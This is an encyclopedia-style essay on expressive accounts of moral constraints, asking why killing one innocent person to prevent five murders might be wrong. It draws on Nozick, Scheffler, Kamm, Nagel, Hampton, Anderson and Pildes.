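# Expressive accounts of why one may not commit a violation to prevent others

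## What is the puzzle about committing one violation to prevent several?

Expressive accounts of moral constraints are theories in normative ethics, the study of which acts are right or wrong. They try to explain why, as many people believe, it is wrong to kill an innocent person even when doing so would prevent several similar killings. On these accounts, the killing is wrong because of what the killer expresses about the victim.

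The conviction needs explaining because it seems self-defeating. People who hold it think that killing the innocent is terrible, yet they insist on a course that leads to more of it. Consequentialists, who judge an act only by the states of affairs it brings about, will usually say that one should do the killing. The puzzle is mainly for deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

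### The five-murders case

Five people are each about to murder a different innocent victim. An uninvolved person can stop all five murders, but only by killing a sixth innocent person. Richard Yetter Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) presents roughly this case and leaves readers to imagine how one death would stop the others. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers one possible story, in which a mob is rampaging through part of a town, killing and burning, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent of the crime that enraged it.

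Readers of any such story may look for a way out. Perhaps the agent could call the police, or perhaps the killing would set a dreadful precedent. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, rules these out by stipulating that the agent has no other options and that nothing else of moral importance follows from either choice. These stipulations favour neither side and only ensure that people who disagree about the case are disagreeing about the same thing.

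A *constraint* is a moral rule that forbids an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. A rule against killing that allowed one killing whenever it would prevent two would not be a constraint. A *violation* is an act that breaks a constraint and so wrongs a particular person. Each of the five murders is a violation with its own victim. A *minimising violation* is a violation committed to reduce the total number of violations, and killing the sixth person would be one. Those who think this killing permissible will not agree that it breaks a constraint, but they can read "violation" as "an act of a kind that ordinarily wrongs someone", and the question stays the same. Nozick calls a constraint a "side constraint", and Scheffler calls it an "agent-centred restriction".

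A person can believe in constraints and still think they may sometimes be broken. Scheffler describes a range of positions. At one end, an absolutist would not kill one innocent person to prevent a genocide. Toward the other end, some people would allow one killing to prevent twenty but not to prevent three. The customary example uses five, but everyone in this range faces the puzzle, because they all accept some case in which an agent must keep the rule even though others will then break it more often.

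The choice of act probably affects how compelling readers find the rule. In a doctoral thesis, Bruns (2021) suspects that some philosophers who would approve of killing one person to prevent several killings would be much less ready to approve of raping or enslaving one person to prevent several rapes or enslavements. Bruns doesn't argue for this, but it is a fair warning against treating murder examples as a neutral test. Moral philosophers have discussed so many imaginary killings that the examples may no longer disturb them.

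### Why cases of accident and illness are different

Transplant is a better-known example that looks much like the five-murders case. A surgeon could save five people with failing organs by killing a healthy sixth patient and dividing that patient's organs among them. Most people think the surgeon may not do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* presents the case as a standard objection to consequentialism.

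A fairly easy explanation of that verdict is that killings are worse than deaths from kidney failure, which wrong nobody. Someone who thinks a killing is, say, ten times as bad as a death from disease can tell the surgeon to hold back just by adding up the bad things and choosing the smaller total.

Bruns changes the example so that this explanation no longer works. If the surgeon refuses, a colleague will kill two other patients and use their organs to save the same five. Now someone is killed whether or not the surgeon refuses, and more people are killed if the surgeon does. Bruns makes the same change to the familiar trolley case, in which an onlooker can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In the new version, a villain has tied five people to the track, started the trolley and fled, so the five will be murdered if the onlooker does nothing.

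A theory that explained why killing is worse than letting someone die would therefore not help explain the constraint in the five-murders case. People who accept the constraint there need a different kind of reason.

### Nozick's question

Nozick reached the puzzle by distinguishing two roles that rights can play in a moral theory. A theory can build rights into the goal, so that everyone must try to bring about a society with as few violations as possible, counting graver ones for more. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but aims to minimize violations instead of maximizing happiness. It would require punishing the innocent man to calm the mob. Alternatively, a theory can treat rights as limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations.

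He then raised the obvious objection to his own preferred view: "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?" Here C is any constraint. He asked how someone who cares that people not break a rule can refuse to break it once when doing so would prevent more breaches.

Nozick replied that "individuals are inviolable." He held that side constraints reflect Kant's principle that individuals are ends and not merely means, and that nobody may sacrifice them for other ends without their consent.

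Scheffler thinks the natural reading of this reply is that it appeals to how bad it is for a person to suffer such treatment, and he argues that it fails on this reading. All six potential victims are equally inviolable, and someone will violate at least one of them whatever the agent does. If it is bad to use a person as a means, it is at least as bad for five murderers to use five people. Scheffler makes the same argument about other features that supposedly make violations bad. If the bad feature is that one human being harms another, there will be five such harms if the agent refuses. If it is that a violation corrupts the relationship between violator and victim, five relationships will be corrupted.

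Any answer to this argument, including the expressive one, must do more than identify a feature that makes the killing very bad, because each of the five murders would have that feature too.

### The air of paradox

Scheffler's book first appeared in 1982, and he sharpened its challenge in the article *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985). There he writes of a "distinct air of paradox" around moral views that contain constraints, and asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

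Scheffler traces the apparent paradox to what he calls maximising rationality. If a person accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to take that option. People reason this way when they choose the quicker road to work. Egoists, who care only about their own advantage, rely on this reasoning as much as consequentialists do. Scheffler therefore thinks the puzzle is deep. Even to people who are not consequentialists, common-sense morality can seem to clash with common-sense rationality.

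A defender of constraints may answer that Scheffler has mistaken the goal, because the rule forbids the agent to murder but does not require the agent to ensure that there are few murders. Such a rule is called *agent-relative* because it gives each person a separate aim concerning that person's own conduct, whereas an agent-neutral rule would give everybody the same aim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a phone call would make someone happy. If that is the whole reason for making it, the reason is agent-neutral, and a call that cheered up a stranger just as much would serve equally well. If the reason is that the call would make *the caller's friend* happy, it is agent-relative, because it cannot be stated without referring back to the caller. Preston-Roedder's *Civic Trust* (2017) applies the distinction to coercion. Under an agent-neutral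 principle, everyone should reduce the amount of coercion in the world, if necessary by coercing somebody, whereas under a constraint each person should refrain from coercing anybody, even if others coerce more as a result.

Agent-relative reasons are not odd in themselves. Few people find it paradoxical, for example, that parents have special duties to their own children. But Preston-Roedder argues that the usual sources of such reasons are missing here. Concern for potential victims cannot be the source, since more of them suffer if the agent keeps the rule. The agent's own interests and attachments cannot be the source either, because the rule binds people whatever they want and whomever they love. Calling a constraint "agent-relative" therefore describes its form but does not explain what justifies it.

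Scheffler further objects that if morality gave each person only the aim of avoiding violations of their own, and was indifferent to whether murders happened, it would be hard to explain why someone who stood to gain from a murder should hold back. The explanation has to appeal to something beyond that person's interests, and the natural candidate is that murder is morally objectionable, so it is preferable that none occur. But once the defender grants this, it again seems strange to require an act that results in more murders.

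Not everyone finds this puzzling. Lippert-Rasmussen (1999), in *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, argues that defenders of constraints are not committed to any view about which states of affairs are valuable, and so cannot be at odds with maximising rationality. Bruns develops a related reply, that it may be preferable for no violations to occur than for any to occur, without two being preferable to five. In the children's game Operation, a player has to lift out a plastic piece without touching the metal edge. A player who touches the edge has lost, and touching it twice is no better than touching it five times.

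This seems logically right, but it is hard to accept when applied to murder, since the fifth victim has as much to lose as the first. Bruns goes on to distinguish two complaints. The first is that keeping the constraint is irrational. The second, which Bruns calls the value paradox, is that even if keeping it is perfectly consistent, it seems morally inappropriate to care so much about anything else when other people face a greater harm of the same kind. So the charge of irrationality is probably too strong, but the constraint still needs a justification.

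Yetter Chappell presses the demand with a different argument. Once the agent has killed the sixth person, everyone, deontologists included, should hope very strongly that the killing saves the other five. Yet he argues that a deontologist who thinks the killing wrong should prefer five murders to one killing that prevents them. And a failed rescue, which leaves six people dead, can hardly be worse than six murders committed for fun. Together, these rankings imply that five murders are better than six by more than the enormous gap between a successful rescue and a failed one, even though five murders and six differ by only one murder.

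The step most open to doubt is the one from "it would be wrong to do this" to "everyone should prefer that nobody do it". When a reader rejected that step, Yetter Chappell asked why agents should care about avoiding a wrong that everybody else rightly hopes they will commit. An answer has to give a reason that governs what the agent does to the sixth person and does not depend on how the world goes overall.

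### Where philosophers have looked for an answer

Some explanations focus on the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes agent-centred theories as holding that each person's task is to keep their own agency free of moral taint, but such theories must also deal with the case where all the killings would be the agent's own, which Johnson (2019) discusses in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*. Others focus on the victim's status. Bruns develops Frances Kamm's idea that persons are inviolable and that a morality which permitted minimising violations would deny them this standing. A third group focuses on the relation between agent and victim. Steuwer (2023) defends a general form of this view in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, while Preston-Roedder proposes that only people who observe constraints are worthy of a kind of trust that living together requires. A fourth group focuses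 on what the act expresses. This approach draws on Elizabeth Anderson's theory of rational action and finds support in Sophie Grace Chappell's argument, in *Intuition, System, and the "paradox" of deontology*, that the puzzle disappears once one denies that the role of agency is to bring about goodness.

Answers that appeal to status and answers that appeal to expression can be hard to tell apart. Lippert-Rasmussen complains that when Kamm writes about respect for rights, it is not always clear who or what expresses it. It could be the agent who commits the minimising violation, the people who accept a rule permitting it, or the permission itself. He says he does not understand how a permission could express anything. The simplest expressive account is about what the agent expresses.

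On that account, someone who kills the sixth person treats that person's claim not to be killed as if it did not count, and so expresses contempt for them or denies their standing as someone to whom others owe justification. Saving the five greatly benefits them, but it does not take back what the killer has expressed about the sixth. The constraint holds because of what this agent would express about this victim, however many murders other people are about to commit.

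## What does it mean for an act to express contempt?

The claim that the killer expresses contempt for the sixth person could mean at least three things. The killer might be sending a message, to the victim or to somebody else. The killer might be acting out of contempt, whether or not anyone finds out. Or the killing might have a contemptuous *public meaning*, which is the meaning an act has under shared social understandings, whatever the agent feels or intends. An act that expresses contempt in one of these senses usually does so in all three. A man who spits at a neighbour he despises is sending a message, acting on his feelings and doing something that anyone in the street would recognise as contemptuous. But an act can express contempt in one sense without the others, and an expressive account of constraints is much more plausible on some readings than on others.

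### Message, motive and public meaning

Suppose two dinner guests agree that tapping a glass means "this man is a fool". One of them taps her glass while the host is talking, only to make the other laugh. She has sent a contemptuous message, even though she likes the host and nobody else at the table could tell that the tap was contemptuous.

Now suppose the host privately thinks another guest is too stupid for serious conversation, and so talks to him about the weather all evening. The host acts out of contempt but hides it, and everyone present thinks he is being considerate.

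In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Anderson and the legal scholar Pildes give an example of an act that expresses disrespect through its public meaning alone. A foreign visitor who does not know that people here shake hands ignores an outstretched hand. The visitor expresses disrespect without feeling any or meaning to convey it. Anderson and Pildes also imagine lawmakers who deny black citizens the vote merely to please white constituents. The law expresses contempt even if none of the lawmakers feels it. So something without feelings, such as a law or perhaps a machine, might still express contempt.

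The agent in the five-murders case need not intend to communicate anything. The sixth person may be asleep, and the agent may tell nobody afterwards. If killing were wrong because of the message it sent, the constraint would not forbid killing in secret, which can't be what its defenders have in mind.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler criticised expressive theories of law by examining whether legal acts have meaning in the way sentences do. Anderson and Pildes replied that he had confused expression with communication. A person communicates an attitude only if she intends others to recognise it by recognising that intention, but she can express one just by manifesting it in speech or action. A shoplifter's furtive glances, for example, express her intention to steal, though she does not want anyone to understand them. Adler answered that he had only set out to discuss linguistic meaning, and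 agreed that the two sides had not been arguing about the same point.

Anderson and Pildes also distinguish expressing an attitude from professing it. They imagine a judge who tells a convicted criminal that the crime was horrific and then releases him without punishment. The public would conclude that the judge did not mean it. By the same reasoning, killing the sixth person could still express contempt even if the killer sincerely assured them of their great worth.

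On an expressive account, an act can express contempt for its victim even if the agent feels none. Someone who kills one person to save five is probably acting out of concern for the five, and need not feel contempt for anybody. The account must therefore explain what, other than a hostile feeling, connects the killing with an attitude toward the victim.

### Hampton on moral injury

The philosopher Jean Hampton developed a detailed account of how a wrongful act can express something about its victim. She did so to justify retributive punishment, which is imposed in return for a wrong. Dagger (2011) recounts in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment* that she had earlier defended punishment as a way of morally educating the offender. She came to think that this view neglected the victims of crime.

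In *Correcting Harms Versus Righting Wrongs* (1992), Hampton assumes, following Kant, that all human beings have equal value simply because they are human. She also assumes, following the philosopher of language Paul Grice, that conduct can have meaning, much as words do. In *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, Gero (2010) reconstructs Hampton's argument from these assumptions.

Hampton argues that a person's value generates entitlements, so only certain kinds of treatment are appropriate. Her example is the Book of Kells, a medieval illuminated manuscript so valuable that nobody should burn it. Someone who intentionally burns it denies that it is entitled to better treatment, and Hampton infers that they also deny that it is so valuable. In the same way, someone who intentionally disregards another person's entitlements denies that person's value.

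This denial cannot lower the victim's real value, since on a Kantian view nothing could. But it can make the victim seem to be worth less than they are. Hampton says that such an act "diminishes" the victim.

The appearance of degradation can then encourage people to believe that the victim really lacks the value that generates those entitlements. Hampton regards this damage to the acknowledgement of the victim's value as a *moral injury*. Another kind of moral injury, she holds, occurs when a wrongful act deprives people of what their value entitles them to, such as their lives or bodily safety.

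In her main example, a white farmer burns a black farmhand and the man's four sons, and mutilates one of them. He inflicts both kinds of injury. To isolate the damage to acknowledgement, Gero changes the case so that the farmer only spits on the men in front of other farmers and farmhands. The physical harm is now trivial, but the farmer still encourages everyone watching, including the victims, to think that these men do not matter.

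Punishment is meant to put this right. In *Forgiveness and Mercy*, her 1988 book with Jeffrie Murphy, Hampton describes retributive punishment as a defeat of the wrongdoer that "symbolizes the correct relative value of wrongdoer and victim". In a review of Hampton's essay collection *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, Matravers explains that the punishment should reject the wrongdoer's message of superiority in a way that affirms that the two are equals.

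Using this account to explain constraints takes it beyond that purpose, and its last step fits them poorly. Gero notices that Hampton wavers between saying that diminishment causes moral injury and that it constitutes the injury, and argues that she would do best to treat the appearance of degradation as a cause. But then the injury depends on what people come to believe. If nobody learns of the sixth person's killing, it may do very little damage to the acknowledgement of that person's value. Five murders would also presumably do more damage than one, which brings back Scheffler's argument against Nozick.

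### Wronging someone without further damage

Anderson and Pildes hold that a person suffers an *expressive harm* whenever someone treats them according to a principle that expresses a negative or inappropriate attitude toward them. Suppose your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. You have to look at the litter and pick it up, but you would have the same trouble if the wind had knocked over their bin. The expressive harm lies in their disregard for your interests, which they express even if they aren't trying to tell you anything. If they dumped the bottles conspicuously to declare their enmity, they would also be communicating an attitude.

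The expressive wrong is complete once the agent has acted on the objectionable principle. Anderson and Pildes recognise that victims can also suffer effects such as hurt feelings or a lower reputation, but they classify these as nonexpressive harms.

The reasons a person acts on supply the connection between principles and attitudes. On Anderson and Pildes's account, an attitude toward someone is a complex set of dispositions to notice things about them, to have certain emotions, and to deliberate and act accordingly. A loving parent who sees a toddler poking a key into an electrical outlet is alarmed, and the alarm presents the danger as an urgent reason to step in. To express an attitude through action is to act on the reasons which that attitude provides. The basic rule of an expressive theory therefore takes the following form, where G is a goal and A is an act:

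*Take (or do not take) G as a reason for doing A.*

Anderson and Pildes adapt three examples from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard to show how such a rule works. Someone might avoid visiting their mother in hospital so as not to infect her, avoid visiting her to spare themselves unpleasantness, or avoid watching television to spare themselves unpleasantness. Only the second seems wrong. The wrong lies in treating one's own comfort as a reason not to visit one's mother, which Anderson and Pildes call callous. The act itself can't be to blame, because staying away is fine when the reason is infection, and neither can the goal, because avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason to turn off the television.

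In the five-murders case, G is preventing five murders, which is clearly a good goal, and A is killing the sixth person. Anderson and Pildes's test is whether a person with the right attitudes would accept G as a reason to do A. Defenders of the constraint will say that nobody who properly respected the sixth person would treat preventing the five murders as a reason to kill that person. Anderson and Pildes do not think that every act of a certain type, such as killing or lying, is forbidden whatever the consequences, a view they call "vulgar deontology".

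That is a reconstruction, however, and the formula does not prove it. Someone who thinks the killing permissible can accept the formula and say that a respectful person *would* take the five murders as a reason to kill. Anderson and Pildes acknowledge a similar limit. They hold that an expressive theory specifies the form of constraints, whose content has to come from other values, such as equal concern and respect. The formula does identify a wrong that can occur without witnesses. The wrong consists in breaking a rule about which reasons people may act on, not about how much respect they should bring into the world.

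### Who decides what an act means?

According to Anderson and Pildes, the agent's own opinion does not settle what an act expresses. Teenagers who blare a car horn late at night may only want to call a friend outside, but they still express inconsiderateness toward the neighbours, because they have failed to treat their peace and quiet as a reason to do something else. A reviewer may be unaware of her contempt for a novelist and simply find it hard to imagine that he is capable of sophistication. In another example, a white guest arriving at a hotel fails to notice the suit and briefcase of a black man near the entrance, takes him for a valet and hands him his car keys. The guest has insulted the man, however sincerely he protests that he meant no offence.

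The reaction of the people affected does not settle whether an act expresses contempt either. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), black residents challenged a traffic barrier that closed an all-white enclave to through traffic, where most of the drivers were black. Residents and expert witnesses testified that the barrier was humiliating, but the US Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose and no violation of the Constitution. Anderson and Pildes leave open whether the Court was right about this barrier, but they agree that a court may consider the residents' reaction without treating it as decisive.

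Even general agreement does not settle whether an act expresses disrespect. Not long ago, Americans commonly accepted that men in business could routinely compliment female colleagues on their looks without disrespecting them. Anderson and Pildes think the habit insulted many working women before people generally recognised the insult. It contradicted the norms of professional conduct that men took for granted among themselves, and it fitted a tradition of keeping women out of positions of responsibility. On this view, an act can have a public meaning that the community has not yet recognised, as long as the meaning would be "recognizable" to its members if they scrutinised their own practices carefully enough.

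Some critics distrust the whole idea. In *Expressing Doubts about Expressivism*, Hurd (2005) suggests that expressive theories of punishment are "conceptually troubled, if not incoherent" because they rely on the "social meanings" of crimes and punishments. The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a more specific criticism.

Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people can value something in a particular way only in a society that has norms for expressing that kind of valuing. To honour someone, for example, one must do something that counts socially as honouring them, such as applauding or treating them with deference. In her response, *Making Sense of Value*, Piper (1996) accepts this for honouring, which she compares to promising, but she thinks it is much too strong for other attitudes. People still feel affection when they conceal it or express it badly, and gratitude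 when they can find no words for it.

Piper describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her what looks like a ring box. Inside is a ceramic pin with a cartoon clown's face, and the woman is shocked. Perhaps he wanted to present himself as her clown, or to say that they should not lose their sense of humour. He plainly values her but lacks the social resources to show exactly how. Piper complains that Anderson's analysis "disses dorks, geeks, nerds, and dweebs".

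Piper's more serious worry is about social change. If attitudes could exist only where a society already had norms for expressing them, it would be hard to see how anyone could invent a new way of expressing one. Anderson herself says that when a society lacks adequate norms for its members' considered valuations, the rational thing to do is create some. Piper replies that people must then be able to have those valuations before the norms exist.

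Piper also imagines a man who moves among three communities and is an outsider in all of them. His experience has given him good reasons to value solitude, but nobody around him would accept them as reasons. She argues that his values can be rational whatever any community thinks of them. She makes the same criticism of Anderson's expressive norms in *The Problem of Moral Justification*, a chapter of a later book.

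Much of this concerns what it takes to *have* an attitude, and an expressive account of wrongdoing can concede it. The man with the clown pin may love the woman deeply and still have given her an insulting present. The best reply about what an *act* means is in Anderson and Pildes's later discussion of the office compliments. If a meaning only has to be recognisable, a few dissenters can be right about what an act expresses while nearly everyone else is wrong. They can then persuade the others by pointing to the community's existing practices.

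This reply seems good, but it depends on the community having suitable practices to appeal to. Working women could appeal to the way professional men treated one another. But a society might always have approved of killing one person to prevent several murders, with everybody willingly running the risk of being that person. It is hard to see what its members could appeal to in order to interpret such a killing as contemptuous. Someone who believes that the constraint would hold even there cannot rely on local understandings alone, and would have to argue directly that respect for a person rules out treating the prevention of other murders as a reason to kill that person.

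### Contempt and the denial of standing

*Contempt* is the attitude of ranking a person too low for their claims to count. Denying someone's *standing* means refusing to treat their claim as binding, which a person can do without ranking anyone.

Gero uses two characters, Leopold and Stanley, to explain how rights work. Suppose Leopold owes Stanley 50,000 francs but announces that he does not have to pay, because he has decided to give the money to a hospital. Leopold may admire Stanley more than anyone else he knows, but he is still treating Stanley as someone whose claim he may set aside on his own authority. Conversely, a snob may think that his tailor's claims are beneath his notice and still pay the bill because he is afraid of being sued.

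Hampton's argument about the Book of Kells leaves no room for this distinction, because she moves directly from denying an entitlement to denying the value behind it. Gero qualifies the step a little, allowing that an act which contradicts a claim may deny only the importance of the person's value. But a consequentialist who kills a sixth person to save five could reject even this weaker version. They can say that the sixth has exactly the same value as everyone else, that this value matters enormously, and that it still does not generate a claim against being killed in such a case. They may be mistaken about what people's value entitles them to, but they do not obviously have a low opinion of the victim.

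Hampton's treatment of minor offences supports the same conclusion. She concedes that tax evasion does not look much like an attempt to demean anyone, but answers that free riding symbolises something about the worth of its victims. Dagger agrees, taking her to mean that tax evaders act as if they were more important than the people whose cooperation they exploit. This is persuasive because tax evaders benefit at other people's expense. The agent in the five-murders case gains nothing, and might gladly die in the sixth person's place if that would prevent the murders. The agent's reasoning even seems to presuppose equality, since the usual thought is that five deaths are worse than one because all six people count equally.

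If a killing for good ends expresses either attitude, it more plausibly expresses a denial of standing. The agent decides whether the sixth person lives by comparing totals, and goes ahead despite that person's refusal to be killed. The agent treats the sixth person's interests as important but their claim as something that can be set aside.

Even this needs more argument, because people often override a claim without denying it. Someone who misses a promised lunch to drive a stranger to hospital has not treated the promise as worthless, and will normally apologise to the friend. Anderson and Pildes similarly observe that when a state redistributes land, even token compensation can express its recognition that it is seriously harming the owners for a justifiable end. A defender of the expressive account has to show that killing the sixth person is more like Leopold's refusal to pay than like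 the missed lunch.

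## Why would saving five people not cancel what is done to the one?

Suppose Leopold owes Stanley 50,000 francs, but Leopold's hospital would do more good with the money than Stanley would. Leopold still owes Stanley, and the patients' recovery does not reduce the debt, because he never owed the money to them. Expressive accounts treat killing one person to save five in much the same way. Saving the five does not cancel the wrong done to the one, because the one is the person whose standing the killer has denied.

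### The argument in steps

The following argument is a reconstruction, and none of its sources presents it in this form. It draws mainly on Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972) and Frances Kamm's work on rights, and it takes the idea of expression from Anderson and Pildes.

1. The sixth person has a claim against the agent that he not kill her. She has not waived it, and she has done nothing to forfeit it.
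2. If the agent kills her in order to prevent the five murders, he treats this claim as void.
3. In treating her claim as void he denies her standing, and the denial is directed at her. It is her position that he denies, and she is the person to whom he owes a justification.
4. Only something about her, or something between her and the agent, could cancel the denial. Her consent might do so, but the rescue of five other people does not.
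5. If nothing cancels the denial, benefits to other people cannot make up for it.
6. So the agent may not kill her, even though five people will be murdered if he refuses.

Step 5 does not follow from the steps before it. Suppose the agent could stop the five murders by shouting at a passer-by that he is worthless. Saving the five would not cancel the insult, and the agent would owe the man an apology, but the agent should obviously shout anyway. So a wrong can be worth committing even when it remains uncancelled, and someone who accepts the first four steps might say the same about the killing.

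Anderson and Pildes's rule about reasons would close this gap if it ruled out the five murders as a reason for killing her, but the rule alone does not establish that. A defender could instead say that a claim against being killed is far weightier than a claim against being insulted. That seems true, but if weight decides the question, preventing enough murders might outweigh even the claim against being killed.

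### Counting a right and complying with it

A careful killer would object to step 2 by saying that he did not treat the sixth person's claim as void, because he gave it the same weight as each of the other five.

Kamm answers that a right contains instructions, and that disregarding them "shows disrespect for the right, not respect for it". The one person's right includes the instruction not to kill her. If the agent counts her right along with those of the five and then kills her, he has not complied with it. He has therefore not respected her right and, on Kamm's view, has not shown respect for rights in general either.

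In a note to *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that Kamm may only be stipulating how she uses the verb "to respect". If so, she has solved her puzzle "by definitional fiat". Someone who kills one person to save five could then reply that he protects rights even if he doesn't respect them in her sense, and ask why respect in that sense should matter more than five lives.

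The charge that Kamm merely stipulates a meaning for "respect" is probably unfair, because to respect a refusal is ordinarily to comply with it. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion, and the hospital's director tells her doctor that if he gives her the blood anyway, the staff will honour five other patients' refusals that they would otherwise have ignored. If the doctor agrees, he causes the hospital to respect more refusals, but nobody would say that he respected hers. The charge still has some force, because a fact about how people use a word cannot show that the doctor acted wrongly.

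Kamm also cannot say that the number of violations is unimportant. In *Frances Kamm*, a long interview with her, Voorhoeve (2009) suggested that caring about rights might be like caring about friendship. Someone who drops one demanding friend to make two new ones does not show a deep concern for friendship. Kamm rejected the comparison. She thinks that an agent who can protect either one person or five others from a violation, without mistreating anybody, should protect the five. People who care about rights therefore have a reason to want fewer violations, and Kamm needs to explain why they may not act on that reason by committing a violation themselves.

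### Nagel on treating a person as a subject

Nagel's explanation does not depend on the word "respect". Writing during the Vietnam War, he wanted to show that some ways of fighting are wrong even when they are useful. He examines a view he calls absolutism, which holds that nothing can justify murder, by which he means deliberately killing harmless people. It requires that people "avoid murder at all costs, not that we prevent it at all costs".

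He dismisses the suggestion that absolutists just want to preserve their own moral purity. If a person loses that purity by committing murder, it can only be because murder is already wrong for some other reason. He looks for this reason in the relation between the person who acts and the person acted upon.

Nagel starts from the difference between fighting clean and fighting dirty. Suppose a candidate for office is convinced that his opponent is a dangerous demagogue, and learns that the opponent's wife is an alcoholic. He could use this to blackmail the opponent into withdrawing. Apart from being illegal, the blackmail would exploit a weakness that has nothing to do with what makes the opponent worth opposing. Nagel concludes that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about *that person*.

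He bases this on a broader principle, which he admits is difficult to state. Whatever one intentionally does to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject", and one must intend him to receive it as a subject. The treatment should show an attitude toward him, not merely toward the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Surgery meets this condition because a doctor can offer it to a patient face to face as a response to the patient's needs. More surprisingly, so does firing a machine gun at a soldier who is throwing grenades at you, since you are responding to the danger he presents. (A footnote reports the remark that, on this view, shooting at someone establishes an "I-thou relationship".) Shooting the soldier's wife and children to distract him does not meet the condition, even if it would let you capture him alive.

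The sixth person is in the same position as the wife and children. The agent has nothing against her, and nothing about her calls for this treatment. In Nagel's words, he is "merely using the easiest available path to some desired goal", and his act has become a "purely bureaucratic operation".

This does not quite match step 3, in which the agent directs a denial at the sixth person. Nagel's complaint is that someone who acts this way does not address the victim at all. The two can be reconciled, because leaving someone out can itself be an insult, as when people discuss a woman in her presence as though she were not there. Similarly, an agent who decides whether the sixth person lives, and looks only to other people for his reasons, treats her as someone to whom he owes no justification. The reconstruction adds this link. Nagel speaks of the "minimal respect" due to human beings, but his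 principle concerns a missing relation, not an expression of contempt.

He allows that convention can affect what the principle forbids. Punching a man who has insulted you seems to the point, he says, because in our culture a punch is an insult as well as an injury. Sparrow later relies on this concession when applying the principle to autonomous weapons in *Robots and respect* (2016).

### What could the agent say to her?

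Nagel makes a "tentative effort" to explain the principle by asking what one could say to the victim. A rescuer at a fire can tell someone that he has to leave them in order to save the others. A surgeon can tell an unwilling child that he would agree to the operation if he understood. Even a soldier with a bayonet can say that it is "either you or me". But a torturer cannot really tell a prisoner that he has to pull out the prisoner's fingernails to get the names of his confederates. Nor could anyone tell the people of Hiroshima that it was necessary to burn them to give their government a reason to surrender.

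The agent in the five-murders case would have to tell the sixth person something like, "I have to kill you, because five people you have never met are about to murder five others." She might understand this, and even agree that all six people matter equally and that five is more than one, but she could still ask what any of it has to do with her.

Nagel considers the objection that a utilitarian would be quite willing to offer such a justification to the victim, and would expect a reasonable victim to accept it. He replies that this is really a justification to the world at large. Someone who treats another person horribly enters into a special relation with them, and may have to defend the treatment by pointing to other features of that relation. Nagel says this suggestion needs much more development.

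The test has a further weakness. The rescuer at the fire also justifies leaving someone behind by pointing only to other people, not to anything about the person left, and yet this justification is supposed to pass. The same is true of the friend who misses a lunch to drive a stranger to hospital. Their justifications probably pass because they are not *doing something horrible to* anyone, while the torturer is. Nagel draws that distinction earlier in the article. A doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients has not killed the other, but a pilot who bombs a village does kill the civilians living there. So the test relies on a prior distinction between what an agent does to people and what merely happens to them as a result of his choices. It will probably not persuade a reader who doubts that this distinction matters.

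For a reader who accepts the distinction, the test explains something Kamm's remark about respect left open. The agent who refuses to kill can tell each of the five that he cannot stop the murder without killing somebody else, which is very close to what the rescuer says at the fire. If he kills the sixth person, he has nothing comparable to say to her.

On step 5, Nagel says that for the requirement to be absolute, it must rule out any calculation of what would justify breaking it. But he defends absolutism only in a qualified form. When the case for violence is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", a person may have no choice but to do something terrible. Even then, he thinks, the person cannot claim to be justified: "It does not become all right." Circumstances may have left them with no course of action that isn't wrong.

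On this view, saving others never cancels what someone does to the victim, however many are saved. Nagel thinks the benefits can sometimes make the act unavoidable, but even then she keeps her complaint. He gives no figure for how great the benefits must be, but his examples of desperate cases involve a weaker people facing annihilation or enslavement, and five murders seem well short of that.

### How this differs from inviolability

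Kamm has another argument, which Lippert-Rasmussen sets aside and which is easy to mistake for an expressive one. She told Voorhoeve that she arrived at it by imagining an agent who has planted a bomb that will kill five people and can now stop it only by killing someone else. She thought that he may not do so, even though he would be responsible for the deaths either way. So the explanation could not be that each agent should be especially concerned with what he himself does, and she looked for it in the potential victims instead.

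Kamm proposes that people have a status that depends on what it is *permissible* to do to them. If an agent were permitted to kill one person to stop the killing of five, it would be permissible to use anyone in that way, including the five. If the agent is not permitted to do this, the five may still die, but they remain people whom it is wrong to treat that way. Kamm calls people inviolable in this sense. "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons," she wrote in a 1992 article, that would make people less inviolable. Bruns's *The Paradox of Deontology* develops the same idea into a theory that puts the importance of persons ahead of the importance of what happens to them.

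Kamm also uses the language of expression, but for her the *constraint*, or a whole moral system, expresses people's worth, rather than the killer expressing something by killing.

If morality permitted committing one violation to prevent others, but nobody ever committed any, Kamm's account would imply that everybody's status was already lower than it would otherwise have been. On an expressive account, no agent would yet have denied anyone's standing. The two accounts also differ in their order of explanation. Kamm derives people's status from facts about what others may do to them, while an expressive account starts from the idea that people have claims and are owed justification, and then argues that the killing is impermissible because it denies that the victim has this standing.

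Richardson (2008), in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, complains that Kamm's claim, stated so baldly, "borders on the conclusory". To him, it is almost as if morality gave people the status of being protected from consequentialism. He wants some other description of what inviolability consists in. Kamm suspects that the status has something to do with being rational, but when Voorhoeve pressed her on what conception of a person lay behind it, she said that she had not yet managed to articulate one.

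An expressive account is less open to Richardson's complaint, because it can explain what standing is without mentioning the minimising of violations. Leopold, for example, denies Stanley's standing in a case where nobody is trying to minimise anything. But the account must then show that killing the sixth person denies her standing, which the careful killer disputed.

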